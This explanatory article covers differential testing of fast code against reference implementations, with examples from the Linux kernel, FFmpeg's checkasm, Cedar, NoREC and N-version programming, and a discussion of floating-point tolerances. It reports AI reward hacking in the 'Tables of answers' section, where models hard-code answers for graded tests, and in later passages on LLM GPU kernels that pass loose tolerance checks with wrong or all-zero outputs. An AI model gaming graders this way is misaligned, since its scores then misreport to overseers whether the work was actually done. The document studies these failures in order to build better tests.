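# Differential testing of fast code paths against a reference implementation

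## Fast paths, slow paths and the problem of knowing they agree

Differential testing finds software bugs by running two or more programs that should behave alike on the same inputs and examining every input on which their results differ. One of its simplest uses is testing code that has a second version written to run faster.

Programmers often write a computation in the simplest way that works, find that the program spends much of its time there, and add a faster version beside it. The faster version, called a fast path, is specialized for some or all inputs and is meant to return the same results as the simple one. Programmers usually keep the simple version, which can handle inputs that the fast path cannot and can also serve as the reference implementation, the trusted version whose outputs the fast path must match.

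Fast paths gain their speed from assumptions. Python's instruction for looking up an attribute has to handle almost any kind of object, but at a given place in a program the object tends to be the same kind every time. *PEP 659* (Shannon, 2021), a design document for a faster Python interpreter, proposed replacing such instructions, while the program runs, with specialized ones that do the same work much faster as long as their inputs are of the expected kind. When an input is not, the interpreter performs the generic operation instead, and after enough such failures it drops the specialized instruction. Shannon estimated the speedup at roughly 10% to 60%. The change was meant to be invisible to users, as any fast path should be, unless they timed their programs, measured memory or used debugging tools.

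The guard is the condition that determines whether an input takes the fast path. The fallback is the general code that handles all other inputs. A good guard checks what the shortcut relies on and little else. Shannon's shortcut for global variables stores a value's position in a table of names, so its guard checks that the names in the table have not changed but allows the values to change.

The consequences of a wrong guard vary widely. GMP's *15.1 Multiplication*, a chapter in the manual of a library for very large integers, lists seven multiplication algorithms and the size thresholds for choosing among them. The simplest algorithm would give the same product at any size, so a programmer who uses it beyond its threshold loses only time. A mistake is more serious with locks. The Linux kernel documentation's *Generic Mutex Subsystem* describes a fast path for acquiring a mutex, a lock that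 only one task can hold at a time. This path works only when no other task is competing for the lock. The check and the acquisition happen in one indivisible step, because otherwise another task could take the lock between them.

How often a fast path runs also depends on the data. In *Number Parsing at a Gigabyte per Second* (2021), Daniel Lemire measured this for code that converts decimal text into binary floating-point numbers. An existing shortcut, Clinger's fast path, handled every number in a dataset of integers, 8.8% of the numbers in another dataset, and none in a set of random numbers. Tests that used only the random numbers would never have run that shortcut.

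### The guarded form

Write f for the slow version, g for the fast one and P for the guard. The combined program h is then:

h(x) = g(x) when P(x) holds, and h(x) = f(x) otherwise.

Two programs are equivalent when they agree on every allowed input. Whether h is equivalent to f comes down to a single condition. On an input where P fails, h simply runs f, so the two cannot disagree. On an input where P holds, h returns g(x), which is right exactly when g(x) = f(x). So h equals f everywhere if, and only if, g equals f wherever P holds. Outside the guard g may return nonsense, crash or loop forever, and it makes no difference to h. (All this assumes that f and g give the same result each time they run on the same input, and that checking P has no side effects.)

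A guard that is too wide therefore produces wrong answers, while one that is too narrow only sends some inputs to the slow code needlessly. At the extreme, a guard that never holds makes h run f on every input.

### Adding the integers from 1 to n

A small example will serve from here on. The slow version adds the integers from 1 to n in a loop. The fast version uses the formula taught in school, n(n+1)/2. In the C language, with unsigned 32-bit integers, they look like this:

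```c
uint32_t f(uint32_t n) {
    uint32_t total = 0;
    for (uint32_t i = 1; i <= n; i++) total += i;
    return total;
}

uint32_t g(uint32_t n) {
    return n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. When a result is larger, the machine keeps only the remainder after division by 2³² (4,294,967,296). The largest n whose sum still fits is 92,681, so there are 92,682 allowed inputs, from 0 to 92,681.

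f and g are mathematically the same function, but g computes n(n+1) before halving it. That product is twice the answer, so it can overflow even when the answer would fit.

| n | f(n) | n(n+1) on paper | n(n+1) in 32 bits | g(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 110 | 110 | 55 |
| 65,535 | 2,147,450,880 | 4,294,901,760 | 4,294,901,760 | 2,147,450,880 |
| 65,536 | 2,147,516,416 | 4,295,032,832 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
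| 92,681 | 4,294,930,221 | 8,589,860,442 | 4,294,893,146 | 2,147,446,573 |

From n = 65,536 upward, the machine drops exactly 2³² from the product, so g returns a result that is 2³¹ too small. This happens on 27,146 of the 92,682 inputs, about 29%. A programmer who tests g only on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 will not find the error.

The guard "n below 65,536" fixes the program because h then uses the formula only where the product fits and the loop everywhere else. The guard "n at most 65,536" looks similar but gives the wrong result for one input, 65,536, where h returns 32,768 instead of a sum over two billion. A more cautious guard, "n below 60,000", would also be correct, but it would send 5,536 inputs to the loop unnecessarily.

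Compilers make this replacement. *When compilers surprise you* (Godbolt, 2025) examines the machine code that Clang, a widely used C and C++ compiler, produced from a summing loop. Clang had replaced the loop with arithmetic that simplifies to v(v − 1)/2, the sum of the integers below v.

g could also be repaired without a guard, by halving whichever of n and n+1 is even before multiplying. The product is then never larger than the answer, so no input needs the fallback. Lemire's number-parsing algorithm is a similar case. It went into the runtime libraries of GCC 12, Rust 1.55 and Go 1.16 with a check that led to a fallback, which never ran in practice. That alone would have been a poor reason to delete the fallback, since a rare input might still have needed it, but Mushtak and Lemire (2022), in *Fast Number Parsing Without Fallback*, proved that no input of up to 19 significant digits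 does.

### Who knows the right answer?

For the summing example, a tester can settle equivalence by running f on all 92,682 inputs, which takes about 4.3 billion additions and finishes in seconds. Few programs have so few possible inputs; a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸. Barr, Harman and colleagues also note in their survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, that no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

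So testers try a sample of inputs, but they also need to know whether each output is right. Suppose g(81,347) returns 1,161,224,230. It looks like a plausible sum, and nothing has crashed, but it could still be wrong. An oracle is whatever tells a tester whether an output is right, and the oracle problem is that most programs don't have one that is easy to use. Barr and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They define an oracle as a partial function that accepts or rejects the behaviours it covers and may be undefined for the rest. A person can work out expected answers by hand, but slowly. A formal specification would also work, if one exists and is up to date. Testers can recognise a crash as a failure without a separate oracle, but g never crashes. Some programs were written to find answers that nobody knew beforehand, so testers have no known answers to check them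 against.

A second implementation avoids much of this problem. The tester does not need to know the sum of the integers up to 81,347, only to run f as well, see 3,308,707,878, and conclude that something is wrong. A mismatch is an input on which the implementations disagree, under whatever rule the tester uses to compare outputs. Davis and Weyuker, whose work the survey recounts, used the term pseudo-oracle for an alternative version of a program written by a different team or in a different language. It is only a pseudo-oracle because both versions may return the same wrong answer, in which case the tester learns nothing. When the versions differ, the mismatch alone does not show which is at fault, so the tester has to rely on trust in the reference implementation.

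McKeeman, who had been using the method on C compilers, named it "differential testing" in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). His main argument was that it saves human effort. Computers can generate and run millions of tests, but people have to evaluate the results, which takes most of the effort. The usual automatic check, which compares today's output with yesterday's, helps only if yesterday's output was right. Comparing several programs takes more machine time, but people need to look only at the rare tests where the results differ.

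### The 1985 Xerox PARC report

Differential testing was in use before it had that name. *An Effective Test Strategy* (Sturgis, 1985) describes several years of its use at Xerox PARC and covers one project in detail. Sturgis had written about 700 instructions of microcode, the lowest layer of programming inside a processor, to implement eleven operations. These operations count the references to each piece of memory so that the system can reclaim memory no longer in use. They could stop halfway and restart, and a mistake in one could corrupt the machine running the tests.

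To build his test bed, he isolated the microcode as far as he could, giving it a private copy of the reference counts so that it would behave the same way each time. He also wrote a simulation of what the operations should do. A pseudorandom-number generator with a known seed chose sequences of operations for both, and the test program compared the results. When they differed, he could replay the same sequence and narrow it down by repeated halving to the step that failed.

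The simulation was much easier to write than the microcode because it did not have to be efficient. Sturgis also saw an advantage in using simpler code and different algorithms, because the simulation would then tend to contain different mistakes from the microcode. The simulation could have bugs, as long as it behaved differently from the microcode whenever the microcode was wrong.

Writing the microcode took twelve weeks. In four weeks of testing, Sturgis found and fixed 38 bugs in it, along with about as many in the test code. Most appeared within the first 200 tests of a run and none after the first 4,000, although the final run lasted 22 hours and 150,000 tests. When the tests stopped finding bugs, he installed the microcode in a live system, which crashed at once. He found five more bugs in another two weeks.

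Two of the five were in microcode that the random tests had never run. More varied inputs would have exposed them, and so would a tool that recorded which parts of the code had run. No number of tests would have found the other three, because Sturgis had built the same misunderstandings into both the microcode and the simulation. Two of those misunderstandings were already in the prose description he had worked from. He argued that a formal proof would have missed the same three, since whoever wrote the specification would have started from the same description.

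The figures are one programmer's record of his own project, and they count only the bugs he found, so there may have been more. Still, several people then used the microcode for six months without noticing another bug.

### Tables of answers

The problem is more acute when a grader runs a fixed list of tests, and such graders are now used to help train AI models. In reinforcement learning on code, a language model writes a program, an automatic grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task and its grader together are called a coding environment. The grader is often a test suite, as in the environments that the Qwen Team built from real software projects for *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. It can produce test overfitting, where code gives right answers on the graded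 tests and wrong ones elsewhere. The clearest case is a table of answers, which has the form of h: P(x) holds when x is one of the graded inputs, g(x) is the stored answer, and the fallback can be anything, since the grader never runs it. The table is correct and very quick on those inputs, so a grader that tests nothing else will score it as an excellent fast path. In a compiler-writing environment described in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a table like this scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest solution. Estimates of how often models do this vary widely with the setting. On competitive programming problems, *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found only two hard-coded solutions across all the models it compared, each with a guard that matched a single visible test. The Qwen Team's automated review, by contrast, flagged overfitting to visible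 tests in 30% of one model's attempts at repairing software. Overfitting becomes visible when the program is run on inputs that its author never saw. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding models built software agents, eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones.

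## Where the trusted slow version comes from

Testing a program on new inputs requires the correct outputs for those inputs. A reference implementation can supply as many as the tester wants, but someone has to write or find one first. Sturgis wrote his by hand and had to debug it too. Most projects would rather use an existing program, and the risks depend on which one they choose.

### Plain code kept beside the fast code

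The Linux kernel has several versions of many of its cryptographic algorithms, including a generic one in C and others in assembly language optimized for particular processors. All versions of an algorithm should return the same results. Until 2019 the kernel's self-tests checked this with test vectors, which are inputs stored in the source code with their expected outputs. Biggers (2019), in *crypto*, objected that no stored list can cover every case. His new tests generate random inputs, run the generic code on them to get the expected outputs, and compare these with the optimized code's outputs.

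These tests caught an error in the x86 version of Poly1305, an algorithm that computes a short tag from a message and a secret key so that a recipient with the same key can detect tampering. Poly1305 works with numbers too large for one register, so the code splits them into pieces, called limbs, and carries any excess from one limb to another. The x86 code relied on one of these carries fitting in 32 bits, and on rare inputs it did not. The summing function g fails in much the same way. Biggers marked the fix for kernels as old as version 4.3, released in 2015, so the stored test vectors had missed the error for more than three years. Willi (2019), who reviewed the fix, saw the discovery as a sign of the new tests' value. The same comparison also found bugs in crct10dif, a checksum, and an inconsistency in cbcmac, another message authentication algorithm.

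The generic code takes the kernel's developers little extra work, since processors without a specialized version need it anyway. But Biggers expected the random tests, which compare the two versions, to take much longer than the stored ones, and put them behind a build option meant for developers. Recent Linux kernel source still makes the full tests optional and sets the default number of random iterations at 100. Biggers also pointed out that a kernel can be built without the generic version of many algorithms, which leaves nothing to compare the optimized code against.

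A good reference does not help with inputs that nobody tries. Authenticated encryption has to reject altered messages, but the first random tests for it used only genuine ones. Code that accepted every message would have agreed with the generic version on all of these tests. Biggers later added forged messages. Poly1305 broke again in 2025, this time on 64-bit ARM processors. Overstreet, in *Crypto library fixes for v6.16-rc3* (2025), called the bug scary because the results were inconsistent instead of plain garbage, so most of the tests had passed.

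Video software has a more elaborate harness. FFmpeg, a collection of libraries for audio and video, and dav1d, a video decoder, contain many small functions in assembly, each with a plain C version. Their developers compare the two with a tool that FFmpeg's *checkasm* describes. A checkasm test for the summing functions f and g might look like this:

```c
checkasm_declare(uint32_t, uint32_t);
if (checkasm_check_func(get_sum(cpu), "sum")) {
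    for (int i = 0; i < 1000; i++) {
        uint32_t n = checkasm_rand() % 92682;
        if (checkasm_call_ref(n) != checkasm_call_new(n))
            checkasm_fail();
    }
    checkasm_bench_new(92681);
}
checkasm_report("sum");
```

get_sum(cpu) returns the version the library would use on a processor with the given features. With all special features switched off, it returns the C version, f, which becomes the reference. With the features on, it returns g. The loop draws a random n from the allowed range and runs both versions on it. Because g is wrong on about 29% of those inputs, ten draws would miss the bug only about 3% of the time. The last steps time g and report the outcome.

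Most of the real functions write into blocks of pixels instead of returning a number. FFmpeg's *Writing Tests* gives the procedure for those:

1. Allocate two output buffers with spare room around the edges, and fill both with the same constant byte.
2. Fill the input with random bytes, or with a mixture of random bytes and awkward values.
3. Run the C version into one output buffer and the assembly into the other.
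4. Compare the two buffers, spare room included, so that a function that writes past its boundary also causes a mismatch.
5. Repeat for other block sizes.

If the function changes internal state, the test starts both versions from identical copies of that state and can compare the copies afterwards. A failing run prints its random seed so a programmer can repeat it exactly.

checkasm also detects faults that have nothing to do with the output. A function must leave certain registers and the stack as it found them. C compilers take care of this, but an assembly programmer can forget, and the damage may appear only much later, in some unrelated function. The tool therefore inspects the registers and the stack after each call to the new version.

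New checkasm tests keep finding old bugs. Rheinhardt (2025) recorded in FFmpeg's *Commit graph* that a test he added in October for CAVS, a video format, had already exposed an error in the code that predicts motion between frames. In December he wrote another test, mainly to measure speed, and found a bug in assembly for ARM processors. The functions process coefficients sixteen at a time and then handle the remainder. According to Rheinhardt's fix, *avcodec/{arm,neon}/mpegvideo* (2025), they were written on the assumption that the remainder was never between 5 and 8, but it can be when the decoder stores the coefficients in one particular order. The fix accidentally deleted a line that set a variable's starting value. Storsjö (2025) noted with surprise in *avcodec/{arm,neon}/mpegvideo* that checkasm still passed when the code was compiled with GCC, but failed with two other compilers.

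The harness can also be at fault. In *aarch64*, Storsjö (2024) fixed a function that had scrambled the last 16 of every 48 values. Its checkasm test had missed the bug because it compared only half of the output. In *tests/checkasm/llviddsp*, Kim (2026) found the same mistake in a different test, which counted values instead of bytes, although each value took up two bytes. Even with a correct C reference, neither test would have detected errors in the half it skipped.

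Sometimes developers narrow the comparison on purpose. Avison (2022), in *checkasm*, limited the inputs of a test for a video transform so that both the existing 32-bit ARM code and his new 64-bit code would pass. He argued, perhaps correctly, that real video might never contain the excluded values, but a pass does not show that the code handles a file that does contain them. In other cases there is no plain version. DROOdotFOO (2026) added tests for two image formats that could measure speed and check registers but not correctness, because FFmpeg had no C function to compare with. Making old code testable can also slow it down a little. The FFmpeg Technical Committee's *Decision on H.263 DCT dequantization* (2024) settled a dispute over one such change by ruling that the tests and easier maintenance might be worth a small loss of speed, provided someone measured the loss.

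### The previous version of the program

If a program has had more than one release, the previous release can serve as the reference. It already exists, and if people have been using it for months, they have probably found its worst bugs. Google's engineers test this way on a large scale. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (2019), surveyed 117 of them from 110 teams, interviewed five, and analysed the logs of 2,104 test projects.

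A typical test there runs the old and new versions of a whole system on a large sample of real data and lists the differences. About 70% of the respondents used an old version that was in production or that their team had marked as good. Roughly a fifth saved the old version's outputs and reused them, to avoid rerunning the same program on the same data. Two-thirds of the tests took between a thousand and a million records as input. The engineers used these tests mostly to check whether a change in one component had affected someone else's features, for which they could hardly have written down the expected results. They did not treat the tests as a replacement for small, precise ones. One respondent credited the method with finding hundreds of bugs that other tests had missed.

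The old version is a reference only for behaviour that nobody meant to change. The test reports a bug fix as a difference and misses any bug that both versions share. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are intended, and a change that affects every record can hide an accidental difference among thousands of deliberate ones.

In large systems, some differences come from the time, the network or the order in which parallel jobs finish rather than from the code, so the same program can give different outputs on the same data. One team ran its test with identical programs on both sides and got a report of a significant regression. It also said that it could not detect a slow decline, or even a small sudden one, through the noise. About 50 respondents complained of unreliable results, and 66 complained of slowness, which was the most common complaint. In the logs, either a third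 or three-fifths of the 282,423 runs ended with differences for engineers to read. The exact share is unclear because the study's table and text swap the two figures.

The slow code's last version is a better reference for a fast path than a previous version is for most changes, because a programmer who replaces slow code with fast code intends it to produce the same output. The two versions should agree on every input, and any difference deserves attention.

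### A formal model

Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what to which resource. A mistake in the program that applies the rules could let a stranger read private files, so the developers wanted more than an older version to compare with. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how they wrote a compact model of the language in Lean, a programming language that also lets people write mathematical proofs a computer can check. They wrote the production code separately in Rust, with attention to speed. Because the Lean model can be run, they could give both versions the same randomly generated rules and requests and compare the decisions.

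The model is trusted because the developers proved properties of it, such as that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. During the proofs they found four bugs in Cedar's validator, the component that checks rules for mistakes before anyone relies on them. Random testing found another 21 bugs in various parts of the system, some by comparison with the model and others by tests of general properties, such as that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule. The developers needed the property tests for the parts of Cedar that the model leaves out.

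The proofs and the comparisons catch different mistakes. If the validator's design is wrong and both programs follow it, they agree on every input, and only an attempt at a proof is likely to expose the flaw. A mistake in the Rust code does not affect proofs about the Lean model, but it produces a mismatch as soon as a random input triggers it.

The formal model takes the most work of all these references. Each feature has to be written twice, someone has to prove theorems about one of the copies, which few programmers know how to do, and the model and code then have to be kept consistent. Sturgis's warning about proofs still applies, because a proof that rules that forbid an action override rules that permit it does not show that they should.

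### The same program by a slower route

A tester can sometimes get a slow version from the fast program itself. For example, when a database searches for rows that meet a condition, its optimizer tries to avoid checking every row, such as by using an index, which is a sorted list of the values in a column. These shortcuts are fast paths, and a faulty one silently omits rows or returns too many.

Rigger and Su (2020), in *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction*, found a way around the optimizer that requires no change to the database. Their method, NoREC, rewrites the query. It takes the condition out of the WHERE clause, where the optimizer can use it to skip rows, and puts it among the values to return, where the database has to evaluate it for each row. They used a pair like this one to expose a bug in SQLite:

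```sql
SELECT * FROM t0 WHERE c0 GLOB '-*';
SELECT c0 GLOB '-*' FROM t0;
```

The condition is true for any value whose text begins with a minus sign. The table had one row, containing −1. The second query returned "true" for that row, so the first should have returned the row, but it returned nothing. In general, the number of rows from the first query should equal the number of "true" results from the second.

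Rigger and Su used this method to find 159 previously unknown bugs in SQLite, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and CockroachDB, and the developers fixed 141 of them. Only 51 of the bugs were wrong results caused by optimization. The others were crashes and unexpected error messages, which a tester could have recognised without a reference.

The slow version here takes almost no work to create and is always up to date. Its weakness is that both queries run much of the same code. If SQLite implemented GLOB itself incorrectly, both would return the same wrong answer.

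Ordinary libraries offer similar opportunities because they often provide several ways to do the same thing. *Cross-Checking Oracles from Intrinsic Software Redundancy* (Carzaniga, Goffi and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from Guava, a Java library by Google. Its put method stores a value under a key, and putAll stores a whole collection of values, so calling putAll with a collection of one should have the same effect as calling put. In about 40 hours, the researchers went through the documentation of several libraries and wrote down 529 such equivalences for 873 methods. Their tool checks each equivalence automatically whenever a test calls one of the methods.

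The two methods in the example have different code, but both may call the same inner function to add a value. As Carzaniga and colleagues acknowledge, methods that share code can return the same wrong result, and some methods do little more than call each other. The tool can also raise false alarms, for instance when a method reads the clock and the second call happens slightly later.

### Several independent programs

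If no single program can be trusted, a tester can compare several written by different people. Compiler testers run the same program through several compilers and treat the most common output as correct, and some builders of training data keep a test only if several human solutions give the same answer. This requires writing everything several times, but with a language model that now takes little effort.

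Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, asked a model for several programs for the same task and measured how often they disagreed. They worked with two quantities. The error E is the probability that a program from the model gives a wrong output on a randomly generated input. The incoherence I is the probability that two such programs, which the model produced independently, give different outputs. If two programs differ on an input, at least one of them is wrong there. The probability that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, so

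I ≤ 2E, or equivalently E ≥ I/2.

If the programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's error on the task is at least 10%, and the tester can work this out without knowing any of the right answers. This assumes that each input has only one right output. When a task is ambiguous, two programs can differ and both be acceptable.

The researchers tried this with 16 models on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, using ten programs per task and a thousand inputs. The programs disagreed on 66% of the HumanEval tasks where the model made errors, and on 69% of those in MBPP. With GPT-4o, increasing the number of programs from ten to fifty raised the detection rate on MBPP from 72% to 81% and the cost from about $9 to $44.

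When the programs all agreed, they were more likely to be right, but still sometimes wrong. The average error on MBPP was 30% over all tasks and 19% on tasks where all the programs agreed. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 11% and 5%.

Comparing two programs from the same model can miss errors they share. Suppose that on some input a fraction e of the model's programs return the same wrong value, and the rest return the right one. Two randomly chosen programs then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% whether a tenth or nine-tenths of the programs are wrong, and zero when all of them are wrong.

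### Did 27 programs fail independently?

The value of a second implementation depends on how likely both programs are to be wrong on the same input. If each fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Engineers relied on this reasoning in N-version programming, a technique for critical systems such as aircraft controls. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority output.

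John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption using 27 programs that students in advanced computer science classes wrote from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine (Knight, 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*). Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran every program on one million random inputs and checked the outputs against those of another program, which they had already tested heavily.

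Individually the programs did well. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, report that six of them never failed and that the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But the failures tended to coincide:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
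| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times, given how often each program failed. Some of the programmers had made the same mistake without speaking to each other. For example, some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a wrong result when a computer rounds the values.

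Supporters of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avizienis, one of its originators, objected to the experiment. They argued that the programmers were students in a class who had worked without the strict development process the technique requires, and so left in errors that professionals would have avoided or removed. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had claimed that these programs did not fail independently, and that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by assuming independence without evidence. They had never claimed the technique was useless. The objection is a fair reason not to expect a tenfold excess everywhere, but it does not justify assuming independence.

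The result is less discouraging for testing than for voting. At most eight programs failed on any one input, so comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure. Two programs that fail on the same input may also return different wrong answers, which still produces a mismatch. The danger is greatest when only two programs are compared, as is usual with a fast path and its reference, and both return the same wrong answer.

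Comparing two outputs shows only whether they differ, so it misses errors that produce the same wrong answer in both. Suppose the programmer who wrote both summing functions had misread the task and thought the sum should stop at n − 1. The loop in f would end one step early, and g would use n(n − 1)/2, with a guard that correctly prevented overflow. The two functions would agree on all 92,682 inputs, but every answer would be wrong except the one for n = 0, where the sum is zero either way. A reference written by someone who had read the task separately might expose the error, though two people can misread the same sentence, as happened with the 27 programs.

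## Deciding when two outputs agree

The summing functions return whole numbers, so a tester can compare their outputs with a single equality test. Many programs need a more careful rule, which may reject good code or accept bad code. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for both faults in checkers, the programs that judge answers in programming contests. They had a language model write a plausible wrong answer, which the checker should reject, and an unusual right answer, which it should accept. They repaired any checker that failed either test before using it to judge other people's code.

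### Exact equality

Where each input has one right answer, exact equality is the best rule, because there is no threshold to set wrongly. But the return value is only part of what a program does. These two Python functions count the different items in a list:

```python
def count_slow(items):
    return len([x for i, x in enumerate(items) if x not in items[:i]])

def count_fast(items):
    items.sort()
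    return sum(1 for i, x in enumerate(items) if i == 0 or x != items[i-1])
```

On [3, 1, 3], the slow and fast versions both return 2, but the fast version also reorders the caller's list. On [1, "a"], the slow version returns 2 and the fast one raises an exception, because Python cannot sort numbers and text together. A test that compares only return values and skips inputs that raise exceptions would miss both faults.

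A full comparison therefore includes exceptions, arguments the code may have changed, and anything it printed or wrote to files. For a whole program, it also includes the exit status, the number a program returns to the operating system to indicate whether it succeeded. As with checkasm, each version needs its own copy of any data the code can change. The fast path also fails if it times out on an input the reference can handle. If the reference times out, the tester learns nothing about the fast path.

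Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, show how much a comparison of ordinary values can miss. They tested 2,638 GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) that language models had written and another system had accepted, and 39.5% failed checks that involve no numerical tolerance. One check ran a kernel five times and required identical bytes. Another put infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the value for results such as 0/0) in the input and required the kernel's output to have them in the same places as the reference's.

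That last check accounts for most of the failures, and without it the figure falls to 8.7%. The kernels' developers may never have meant to support such inputs. Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel was supposed to replace specific code that did pass NaNs on. That seems right for a drop-in replacement, but the 39.5% mostly reflects one kind of behaviour. NaNs also need special treatment in the comparison. Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (1991) explains that a NaN is not equal to anything, including another NaN, so a plain equality test reports a mismatch when both versions correctly return one.

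### Tasks with several right answers

When a graph has several shortest paths between two points and a program may return any of them, its output can be right without matching the reference. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several right answers. *CodeElo* (2025) found 30 such problems in a random sample of 100 contest problems. A single problem can have millions of right answers. For example, if a program must list ten jobs in a workable order and no job depends on another, all 3,628,800 possible orders are right.

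When a problem has many correct answers, exact equality rejects nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues found over 4,000 problems in an older dataset, CodeContests, whose tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, partly because the dataset had no special checkers and partly because many of its test inputs were invalid. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) dropped every problem with multiple correct answers, which keeps the verdicts reliable but leaves those tasks untested.

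One remedy is to put both outputs in a standard form before comparing them. If items may come in any order, the tester sorts both lists. Eolymp, another contest site, sorts the rows that a database query returns unless the task specifies their order. The standard form should remove only differences that don't matter. Turning the lists into sets, for example, would also hide a duplicated row. Plain text needs some standardizing too, because a character-by-character comparison can reject a valid rewrite over an extra space.

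The other remedy is to check a property of the answer. For a shortest path, the checker confirms that the path starts and ends in the right places and that every step follows a real connection, then compares its length with the reference path's length. In its guide for checker authors, Codeforces recommends running the same validation on the contestant's answer and the official one. If the contestant's answer is valid and better, the checker reports a fault in the official solution.

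The property being checked has to be complete, though. A checker for a sorting program that tests only for ascending order will accept an empty list whatever the input, so it also has to confirm that the output contains the same items as the input.

### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Around 10¹⁶ the numbers it can represent are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 is not among them and the machine rounds it to 10¹⁶. The order of operations then changes the result:

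(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Fast code often reorders sums, for example by splitting a long list among several processors and adding the partial totals. Requiring exact equality would reject most such code. It could also mislead the tester about which version is at fault, because the slow loop may be the one that returned the wrong sum.

One way to measure the difference is in units in the last place, or ulps. An ulp is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers of a given size. In Goldberg's example, which uses three decimal digits, the true answer is 0.0314 and the computer returns 0.0312, an error of 2 ulps. In double precision, an ulp is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ just above 1, and 2 near 10¹⁶. A limit of a few ulps suits a single operation or a short formula, but not the example above, where large numbers cancel, because roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁸ doubles lie between 0 and 1.

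Most numerical tests use a different rule, which NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays, applies in its isclose function:

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

The relative tolerance, rtol, allows an error in proportion to the expected value. This allowance shrinks to zero as the expected value does, so an absolute tolerance, atol, is added to it. However, atol can exceed a small expected value and let large relative errors pass. If both tolerances are 0.01 and the expected value is 0.001, the total allowance is 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.01001. An output of 0.009 differs from the expected value by 0.008, so it passes even though it is nine times the expected value. An output of zero would also pass. According to NumPy's documentation, its default atol of 10⁻⁸ is unsuitable for numbers much smaller than one.

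KernelBench is a benchmark in which language models write GPU kernels to replace operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that an output of all zeros passed on 4 of 60 problems when the absolute and relative tolerances were both 0.01. One of the four was softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. Each row had 393,216 entries, so a typical correct value was about 0.0000025. One kernel applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows. Its values were about 384 times too large, but it passed because they were still far below 0.01. For two days the researchers thought it was their best result. They caught another kernel, which had written only 0.3% of its output, because its apparent 283-fold speedup was physically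 impossible.

### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance check is reliable only if the expected value is accurate. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, compared a fast 16-bit kernel with the 16-bit PyTorch code that usually serves as its reference. For one output, the kernel returned 0.00146484 and PyTorch returned 0.0018158. A 64-bit calculation gave 0.00146491, so the fast code was almost exactly right and the reference was 24% off. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs from one kernel library, often for this reason. Sarkar (2026) used a safer method in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, computing the reference in 64 bits and then rounding it to the format under test.

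The tolerance also has to follow the scale of the data. *MKEvolve* (2026) measured the largest errors that correct GPU code made when multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices of random numbers:

| Typical size of inputs (standard deviation) | Largest error, 32-bit | Largest error, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.00000002 | 0.00003 to 0.00006 |
| 1 | 0.0002 to 0.0003 | about 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 32 to 61 |

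Making the inputs a thousand times larger makes their products, and so the errors, about a million times larger, so no single atol could suit both ends of the table. Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the largest error by the largest expected value and requiring the result to be below 5%, with a 2% limit on a similar ratio for the output as a whole. These limits reject both of their bad kernels, but they are still loose for small values that share an output with large ones. If one entry is 1,000 and a few others are near 1, a small entry could be wrong by almost 20 and still pass. A property check, such as whether each softmax row sums to 1, can catch some of the errors these limits miss.

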